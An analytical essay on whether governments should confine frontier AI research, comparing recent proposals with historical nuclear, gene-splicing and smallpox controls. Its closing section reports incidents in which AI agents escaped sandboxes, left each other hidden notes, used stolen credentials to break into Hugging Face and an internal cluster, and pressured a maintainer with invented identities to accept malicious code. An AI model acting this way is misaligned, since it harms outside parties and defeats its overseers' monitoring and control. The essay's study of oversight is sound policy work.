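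Private laboratories need similar controls, so a government that moved the research into its own facilities would still face these decisions, and might find them harder to make. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that such a project would probably aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries, and its leaders would be under pressure to continue. She wants them to be ready to abandon the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely.

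### Proposals from 2026

In July 2026 a group of forecasters published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends the plan and describes it as plausible enough to aim for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how it would work. Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote parts of the scenario.

The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both sides could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models there and selling their services, but no model could exceed a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems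 to work on safety.

Plan A resembles confinement because it would allow frontier training only at approved sites, but companies would do the research. If government inspectors could shut down the chips or prevent a model from leaving, governments would control the sites in practice, regardless of who owned them. The plan would be closer to a licence to train if inspectors could only report violations.

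The plan also rejects the secrecy that MAGIC would require. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that data centres for frontier training would disclose what they were doing, including training methods, while those serving customers would stay private. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights". Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work.

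Publication would also give the latest methods to anyone with hidden chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecasters expect the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips and assume that China might use the rest for a secret military project. They calculate that such a project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason they want to finish within a decade or two, before the agreement breaks down or a secret project catches up.

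*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers confinement as a way to end a worldwide halt. After a period without frontier training, member countries would set up one global development project and keep the original restrictions on everyone else. This would remove competition between companies and let members decide how much effort to put into safety. But it would need perhaps unprecedented coordination, and the project could become much more powerful than any single member state.

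Governments could also move towards confinement without announcing it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes stages in which the US government first demands information, then requires permission for some training and releases, and later brings selected models into secure facilities. Nationalisation would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. China's government has less need to seize its companies because it can already steer them in many ways, and a takeover could destroy the incentives that made them successful. Keeping a few models in secure facilities would not confine frontier research, but it would give a government a place to move that research if it later banned it elsewhere.

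| Plan | Who controls the site | Is the research illegal elsewhere? | Main purpose | Countries | Confinement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The island, 2023 | An organisation like CERN; no governments named | Yes, for attempts at God-like AI | Caution | Probably several | Yes |
| Hammond's Manhattan Project, 2023 | US government | Yes, for "red" research in the United States | Early knowledge of dangerous models | One | Yes |
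| MAGIC, 2023 | An international consortium | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Caution | All that join | Yes |
| US-China Commission's programme, 2024 | US government | No | Speed | One | No |
| Aschenbrenner's project, 2024 | US government | Unclear from Bostrom's description | Speed | One | Unclear |
| Allied partnership, 2024 | Mainly the US government | No, but private projects might eventually get no new chips | A lead that leaves time for caution | Several | In effect, in the fourth phase |
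| Centralised US project, 2025 | US government | Possibly in effect, through the Defense Production Act | Probably speed, with safeguards | One | Possibly |
| Plan A, 2026 | Companies, under US and Chinese inspection | Yes, outside licensed data centres | Caution without a long halt | Two, then others | Depends on the inspectors' powers |
| Global project after a halt, 2026 | The member states | Yes | Caution | Several | Yes |

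Every plan intended mainly as a precaution bans the research outside government facilities, because a careful laboratory would otherwise fall behind unrestricted competitors, and they would produce the most dangerous models. A project intended to beat China has less reason to ban private research, since American companies might help it win, but it may still want their chips and staff.

### Private ownership or a halt

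Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more private companies whose shares people around the world could buy. Governments would still set safety rules, and could forbid a release or stop work on more advanced models. But they would promise not to nationalise the companies. He suggests spreading a company's data centres across several countries, so that no government could easily seize them all. MAGIC would instead bring the computers together so that governments could control them.

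Part of his case concerns who would have a stake. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American national project would exclude the other 95.8%. Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If 4.2% of people own equal shares of the project and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is

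1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

He estimates the figure for the world's company shares at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, stock ownership today, though very unequal, is spread slightly more widely than ownership of a project that belonged equally to all Americans.

That argument does not apply to MAGIC, which would share its benefits among all its members. Bostrom objects that international projects could take years to set up, might be too slow to compete, and would struggle to keep secrets if they drew staff from nearly 200 countries. One version of his own plan also comes close to a monopoly, because governments would help a single company by restricting its competitors' access to chips. The company's shareholders would then control the only leading project, under government rules.

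Under an internationally agreed halt, nobody would do the research, even in a government facility. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, in one place outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) confirms that companies could still offer their current models to customers.

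The halt and MAGIC have the same upper threshold, so they would forbid the same private training runs. They differ on whether anyone should continue such runs. Hausenloy and colleagues think that researchers could find safer designs by working with strong models in a guarded laboratory. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI. They would want alignment researchers to have years of success before the halt ended, and they list a closely monitored global project as another possible condition for ending it.

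*The Closing Window* (2026) treats such a halt as an option that governments should preserve even if they do not want to use it yet. The plan it examines would also restrict research on distributed training, which splits a training run among computers in different places and would make a secret run much harder to find.

### Four cases at the boundary

Suppose a company wants to use 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a general model in its own data centre. MAGIC and the halt would forbid the run, which is 200 times their limit. Hammond would probably make the company use a government data centre, but he left the threshold to negotiation. Belfield would allow the run in the early phases if the company met the ordinary safety rules. Under Plan A, the company would need a licensed site and its model would have to stay below the ceiling, but nobody could be sure in advance that it would. Hogarth's answer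 would depend on whether the company was trying to build God-like AI.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. MAGIC's threshold is low enough that a new model trained with that much compute would be allowed only inside MAGIC's own facility, although anyone can already download gpt-oss-120B.

A limit on training would also let companies use their existing models to do AI research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as training, which would be more intrusive. METR has already attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so a confinement law written now would probably need controls on use from the start.

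In the second case, two university researchers, working with small models and no large computer, discover how to halve the compute needed for any given capability. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce a model that used to need twice as much. To keep the same capability out of private hands, governments would have to cut the limit to 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hammond and the authors of MAGIC both foresaw such discoveries and would lower their thresholds in response. They would have to do it often. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, it halves every

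12 ÷ log₂ 3 ≈ 7.6 months

At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 4.6 months. Even at the slower rate of threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years to restrict the same capabilities. That is below the level at which monitoring would begin under the proposed halt. Belfield concedes that better algorithms would also weaken the case for his proposed partnership, which assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous clusters.

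Neither Hammond nor MAGIC says whether the two researchers could publish their method. The consortium MAGIC proposes would vet its staff's findings before sharing them, because a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models more powerful. But the paper's proposed ban outside the consortium covers large training runs, and the university has not done one.

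Scher and colleagues would forbid research likely to advance general AI. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep a compute limit effective. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. A confinement plan would probably need a similar rule to last. Since researchers rarely know in advance which idea will halve the cost of training, the rule would have to cover a whole field, including people who work on a laptop.

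In the third case, an outside scientist wants to find out whether a powerful model has learned to deceive people. She needs to examine its weights and perhaps train a deliberately deceptive version. Hammond wanted public testbeds where academics could study large models, but thought that deliberately training harmful ones was too risky for a private body. MAGIC would encourage outside work on basic problems, such as interpreting what happens inside a model, and might offer computing power remotely. However, the models that most needed study would be inside MAGIC, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how an outsider would get access to them. They acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

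Under the halt, safety researchers could study existing models but could not train stronger ones to test their ideas. For experiments that took between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and could use only permitted training methods. Inspectors would treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research, even if researchers had designed it to make models safer. Plan A would be more useful to safety researchers because it would let them create misaligned models under close guard and study how they behave.

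Drug companies may want to use a model built at the government site to design medicines. Hogarth would first require proof that the model is safe, a standard so strict that it might keep every model on the island. MAGIC would begin by releasing scientific discoveries that it had checked for danger. Members could later use its general-purpose systems and share the profits, though Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how to divide them. Hammond doesn't say whether a company could sell a model it had trained in a government data centre.

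Belfield answers this case in the most detail. He compares the partnership to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations. Customers could use the model over the internet while its weights stayed at the site. Alternatively, licensed companies in member countries could receive the weights, adapt the model and sell access to it. Monitors would check that the companies did not copy the model or give it dangerous new capabilities. The comparison is imperfect because a power station uses up its fuel, while a thief who copied the weights could use the model indefinitely.

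Confinement would thus only postpone the decision about release. Before a model left the facility, someone would have to judge the same uncertain test results as an official deciding on a release licence. A government that expected to profit from the model would have the same conflict of interest as one that owned shares in an AI company. Belfield suggests that an international agency, based on the one that inspects nuclear plants, could oversee both the partnership and the companies that receive its models.

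## Nuclear research, gene splicing and smallpox as earlier cases of confinement

Belfield's comparison with enriched uranium is one of several that AI planners have drawn with technologies governments once kept in a few guarded places. Three attempts at this kind of confinement are well documented. The United States made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) restricted gene splicing in 1976, and by 1984 the World Health Organization (WHO) had gathered the known stocks of smallpox virus into two laboratories.

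| Case | What the rules confined | How a breach could come to light | What ended or loosened the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy in the United States, from 1946 | Making and owning bomb material, and data about it | Large plants, mining, inspection of contractors | Rivalry with Britain and the Soviet Union, and industry's demand for data |
| Gene splicing, from 1974 | Some experiments altogether, then the riskier ones to more secure laboratories | Reports from scientists and local committees | Evidence that the usual laboratory bacterium was harmless |
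| Smallpox, from the late 1970s | All known samples of the virus | Illness, governments' declarations, chance finds | Nothing so far |

The gene-splicing rules fell short of full confinement, because a private company could lawfully do the same experiments in its own building. But NIH scientists did some of the most worrying experiments in a maximum-security government laboratory, partly to find out whether the rules were necessary.

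### A line between dangerous and safe atomic work

Consultants chaired by David Lilienthal wrote the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, and Dean Acheson's committee submitted it. The consultants first studied a simpler plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They unanimously rejected it because making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve much of the same work, so inspectors would have had to work out what each operator intended.

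Inspections would also have needed a huge staff. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium diffusion plant. They would have had to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that able people would accept such dreary work. They also thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would be slow to recognise a new process, because they could not look for equipment that worked on a principle they did not know.

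The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run everything dangerous. An activity was dangerous if it solved one of three problems: obtaining the raw materials, making enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or turning these into weapons. Uranium mining therefore counted, although a mine alone cannot produce a bomb. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and run small research reactors. With some supervision, they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, containing an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

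This division would have made cheating much easier to detect. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would have been illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have had to find the mine. MAGIC would apply the same logic to large training runs, but these are harder to recognise than mines, because a data centre training a forbidden model can look from the outside much like one answering customers' questions. Unless governments also controlled the chips, they would again have to check whether a lawful business was doing something unlawful, which the consultants thought inspectors could not do.

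The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move, so they wanted the Authority to do its own research on atomic explosives and be the first to know when a safe activity had become dangerous. Denaturing, which meant adding isotopes that were supposed to make plutonium unsuitable for bombs, soon showed why this mattered. A group of experts had to clarify how much safety it offered, because the public had misunderstood. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of those isotopes. A compute threshold for AI would need similar revision much sooner.

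The Authority was never created. The United States presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

### The American monopoly, and why it lasted eight years

The monopoly that did emerge was national. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all plutonium, enriched uranium and similar fissionable material in the country. The Commission also owned every plant that produced such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run its plants under contract if they accepted frequent inspections. The Department of Justice (1957) later summarised the law as barring private industry from owning either the material or the facilities to make it.

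Research outside the government continued, and Congress told the Commission to support it. The Commission had to distribute enough material for widespread independent research, as long as nobody received enough for a weapon. The law's threshold was a quantity of material, much as MAGIC's would be a quantity of computation.

The controls on information had no such threshold. "Restricted data" included all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. The definition applied no matter who had made the discovery. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Contractors could not give anyone access to the data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated that person.

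Unlike MAGIC's plan, the 1946 Act also set rules for discoveries made outside the government. An inventor who found a better way to enrich uranium had to describe the method to the Commission, normally within 60 days, unless a patent application already described it. The inventor could not patent a method that was useful only for enriching uranium, and could go to prison for telling the wrong person about it.

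These rules gave the government firm domestic control but did not preserve its lead over other countries. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, helped by spies who had worked inside the wartime project under military security.

Congress opened the field to private companies in 1954, although the danger had grown now that both superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to competition between countries. Forecasters saw no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be the first to offer it to the world. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won this race. The government also wanted to show that a technology known for destroying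 cities could do some good.

Company representatives also pressed for change, telling Congress in 1953 that they could make progress only if it eased the limits on information. In February 1954, President Eisenhower told Congress that economic atomic power had seemed very remote in 1946 but was now clearly in sight (Davis, 2013, *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*). The commissioners themselves argued against keeping their monopoly, and *Time* reported their warning that "complete Government dominance" of the industry could change American society as much as nuclear power itself. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) also argued that allies needed some of the secret information for their defence and that private investment would eventually relieve taxpayers of the commercial costs.

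The government gave up parts of its monopoly in stages. The new law allowed companies to own reactors if the Commission licensed them, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and never opened weapons production to private owners.

The Commission now had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and Walker and Wellock judge that these duties proved incompatible. In 1956 a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, on Lake Erie. The Commission granted the permit even though its own panel of safety experts had reservations, and the decision damaged confidence in its judgement. An agency that ran a national AI project and also licensed private laboratories would face the same conflict.

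Few companies planned nuclear plants once they were free to build them. The Commission offered to do research for them and to waive fuel charges for seven years, yet by August 1955 only five companies or groups had announced plans for a plant. Participants at a 1957 business symposium expected no quick profits for about a decade. The government monopoly gave way after eight years even though little money was at stake. A monopoly on frontier AI would come under much heavier pressure from the start, because frontier models already have paying customers and investors have far more money at stake.

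A careful inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that model weights have been copied, because copying leaves the original intact. The thief can also make as many further copies as storage allows.

### Gene splicing and the four levels of containment

The scientists doing gene splicing were the first to worry about it. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, Berg's graduate student, wanted to see whether the virus's genes would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that she had already shown that *E. coli* would take up the ring of DNA she meant to use as a carrier.

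*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about the plan at a summer course, telephoned Berg to object to putting SV40 genes into something that could grow in people's intestines. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Nobody knew whether SV40 could cause cancer in humans, though some batches of polio vaccine had already exposed many people to it.

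In 1974 Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments voluntarily. About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with suitable precautions. NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in 1976. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, describes four levels of physical containment:

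- P1 was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory.
- P2 added safety cabinets for certain operations.
- P3 drew air inwards through the whole laboratory, so that less could drift out.
- P4 confined all experiments to airtight cabinets, which scientists reached into through fixed gloves.

The guidelines also required biological containment. For some experiments, researchers had to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients rarely found outside the laboratory and was sensitive to sunlight and bile, so a microbe that escaped would probably die. AI developers have no reliable equivalent, because stolen weights work just as well on the thief's computers.

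Violations would have been hard to detect from outside because a gene-splicing experiment needed no large plant or rare material. NIH therefore depended on scientists, their universities' safety committees and the threat of losing grants. The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject by the end of 1977, some of which would have covered private companies too, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

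A few local governments acted instead. The city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the problem. The board's members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, began with no knowledge of the subject. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

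### Testing the worst case

NIH also tried to measure the danger. The worst case was that a bacterium carrying a tumour virus's genes would spread the virus to people. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested this with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. Mice catch polyoma very easily and then make antibodies to it, so a blood test can reveal even a mild infection.

Time's *Doomsday* reported plans to do gene-splicing experiments in a white trailer behind a barbed-wire fence at NIH's Bethesda, Maryland, headquarters while NIH converted old germ-warfare laboratories at nearby Fort Detrick. The polyoma work took place at Fort Detrick under P4 conditions.

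The team first needed to know how infectious the virus's DNA was without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the intact virus. The typical infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, or very roughly 20 million to 200 million copies of the virus's genes. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times that dose, did not become infected.

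In the main experiments, the team spliced the polyoma genes into plasmids (small rings of DNA) and into viruses that infect bacteria, and grew them in weakened *E. coli*. They then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or by injection. Bacteria carrying one copy of the polyoma genes infected no mice by either route. The virus's DNA is normally a closed ring, which the team had to cut open to splice it in, so a mouse cell could not easily recover a working virus. When they joined two copies end to end and injected the purified DNA, some mice became infected, because a cell could cut out one complete ring.

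Supporters of looser rules pointed out that splicing had made a very infectious virus almost harmless. But Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* in December 1979 that the infections from double copies were a warning, because they showed that spliced DNA could cause disease. The experiments support the first view for polyoma in this weakened strain, and for the route people feared most, swallowing the bacteria. They do not show that all viruses and bacteria would behave the same way.

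The results helped to relax the rules, but the process had already begun. Experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had agreed in June 1977 that the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, was harmless and that spliced genes could not make it cause disease. NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments in December 1978 and exempted some entirely. The team published its polyoma results the following March, and in September 1979 the NIH advisory committee voted for a much broader exemption for work with *E. coli* K-12. NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months. By 1983, according to Talbot, scientists had made millions of spliced DNA clones in thousands of laboratories, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

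Containment was useful here because it let scientists study a feared event safely and then change the rules. Hammond's plan for government data centres is based on a similar hope. But *E. coli* K-12 was essentially the same organism in 1983 as in 1979, so one reassuring result could justify years of later work. A test that finds one AI model harmless is much weaker evidence that a successor trained with better methods will be harmless too.

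NIH could enforce its gene-splicing rules by threatening to withhold funds, because universities and grant-funded laboratories did most of the early work. Companies soon had bacteria producing insulin and growth hormone, but NIH could only ask them to comply. Companies pay for nearly all frontier AI research, so a rule enforced through research grants would hardly affect it.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

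Smallpox is the case where confinement has lasted. The last natural case of the disease occurred in Somalia in October 1977. By then, WHO was asking the dozens of laboratories that held the virus to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died the next month. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. WHO inspectors had already found that the laboratory did not meet their standards, and it was due to stop its smallpox work by the end of the year. A government inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but the prosecution of the university failed and nobody has proved the route. Nobody in the laboratory had noticed an escape, and the authorities learned of it only because Parker became ill.

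The case strengthened WHO's campaign to reduce the number of stocks. By 1984 only two laboratories officially held the virus: the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, which later passed its collection to a centre in Siberia. WHO inspects both sites, but elsewhere it relies largely on what governments declare. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the programme had produced large quantities of smallpox for use as a weapon while Moscow was an official custodian of the virus.

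Even an honest government can lose track of what it has. On July 1, 2014, workers clearing a Food and Drug Administration laboratory's storage room on the NIH campus in Bethesda found six vials of smallpox virus, apparently from the 1950s. Tests showed that two still contained live virus. For 30 years, American officials had sincerely but wrongly declared that the country's only stock was in Atlanta.

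A government that can overlook a box of vials for decades could also overlook a copy of a model on an old disk, and there may be many more copies to find. A leaked model might not make anyone ill or otherwise reveal the leak. Whoever obtained it could use it privately, on ordinary hardware if the model was small enough.

Smallpox has been easier to confine partly because there is almost no demand for it and no company's income depends on it. Vaccine makers use a different, much milder virus, so no industry has lobbied for access, though governments have argued for decades about whether to destroy the last samples.

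Confining the smallpox samples also protects less than it used to, because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA fragments ordered by mail for about $100,000. The smallpox sequence has roughly 186,000 letters and fits in a file of less than 50 kilobytes, but turning that file into a virus still takes a laboratory and considerable skill. The weights of a model with 200 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would need only suitable computers to run them.

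## Would confinement make AI safer?

If a thief can carry off a frontier model on a portable drive, somebody should guard the weights closely. It takes a longer argument to show that a government should do the guarding in its own building and forbid the same research everywhere else. That argument needs five premises:

1. A model can cause severe harm before its release, through theft, escape or use inside the company.
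2. Security and testing rules for private laboratories would not prevent this.
3. A government facility would do better.
4. Governments can find and stop equivalent research elsewhere.
5. The danger of one state holding the strongest AI is smaller than the danger that confinement removes.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 33% sure that all five are true, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

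### Harm before release

The best evidence for the first premise is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It traces the trouble to May and June, when the company was training several research models that it never meant to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents in these runs to work alone and offline. But they could use an internal service that supplied software packages, and some discovered they could leave each other notes there. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

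In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted its tests of hacking skill on July 7. Within about a day, agents had found new ways to leave notes and reach the internet. In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other people's computers.

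On July 10, according to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network, and by July 19 they had full control of a research cluster.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a useful check on OpenAI's account because it appeared on July 16, before anyone had linked the intrusion to OpenAI. It describes the same route, in which a malicious dataset ran code on a server and the attacker then used stolen credentials to spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events, and the company found no tampering with its public models or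 datasets.

According to both accounts, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face did not yet know which model the agents used, so only OpenAI's account provides evidence that the main model was unreleased and that no human directed the attack. The harm was not severe. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test and asked the agents to hack something, though not Hugging Face. The incident therefore shows that a model can cause harm before release, but it is weaker evidence of how severe that harm could be.

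On July 30 Anthropic reported three similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a misconfigured test environment run by a third party, which connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

There is less public evidence of theft. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) write that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories. The two, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists, including laboratory staff and former intelligence officers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. They also cite public cases, such as that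 of a former Google engineer who stole trade secrets for Chinese firms. Those cases show that spies and thieves target AI companies, but the claim about weights depends on unnamed witnesses whom outsiders cannot question.

Internal use makes both dangers worse because a company's best model is often unreleased. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anyone who stole it would have had a better model than Anthropic's customers did.

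### Could rules for companies have prevented it?

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents. In late May, an internal team saw one using the improvised message board and others on the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A rule requiring a halt after any unexplained internet access would have applied both times.

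OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors while studying this incident. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. A law could require every developer to do the same.

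The test contributed to the problem. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had little reason to give up, so they tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Testing rules could require developers to check that tasks are solvable, or at least to give agents a safe way to quit.

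Other parts of the incident support the second premise. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agents, but they got out through flaws nobody knew about. An inspector with a checklist would probably have approved the sandbox. Rules also depend on staff who take alarms seriously. thezvi reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argued that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. But a government that moved the research to its own facilities would need many of the same researchers, and a new employer would not by itself change their habits.

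Outsiders currently see only what a company agrees to show them. OpenAI let Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spend six days working at its offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But it asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging whether better rules would have worked.

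METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report had similar limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. This reason will become less reassuring as the models improve. They put less weight on the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

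Better access is possible without moving the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. For its own hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period when they occurred and hear confidential information from employees. Congress could require such access.

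It could also set minimum rules for internal use. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a law that only holds companies to their own frameworks would do little about a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

The premise is much stronger for theft by a foreign intelligence service. Security researchers at RAND, a policy institute, describe five levels of protection for model weights. Level 5 is meant to withstand the world's best cyber-spies, whose organisations may have more than 1,000 staff. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that such an attacker might at the same time recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery and measure a building's power use. A former Israeli intelligence officer told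 Harris and Harris that reaching level 5 would be "really hard".

American companies appear to be far from level 5. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging system, in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' software. A legislature could order companies to reach level 5, but they would probably need the government's help.

### Would a government facility do better?

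A government laboratory also had an incident that July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve simulated hacking challenges. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

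AISI stresses that no model escaped, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. It had accepted the risk of such access with weaker models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on July 25, four days after OpenAI went public about its own agents.

AISI, a government body, made some of the same mistakes as OpenAI. Both gave agents tasks that looked impossible, and neither watched them closely enough. But AISI responded faster. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, while OpenAI took from July 8 to July 19 to detect what its agents were doing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

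Later experiments showed why a facility cannot rely on warnings to keep a model from misbehaving. AISI put Mythos 5 back in the middle of the attack and edited the model's record of events to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attack did not fall, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026). AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm even when the model misbehaves.

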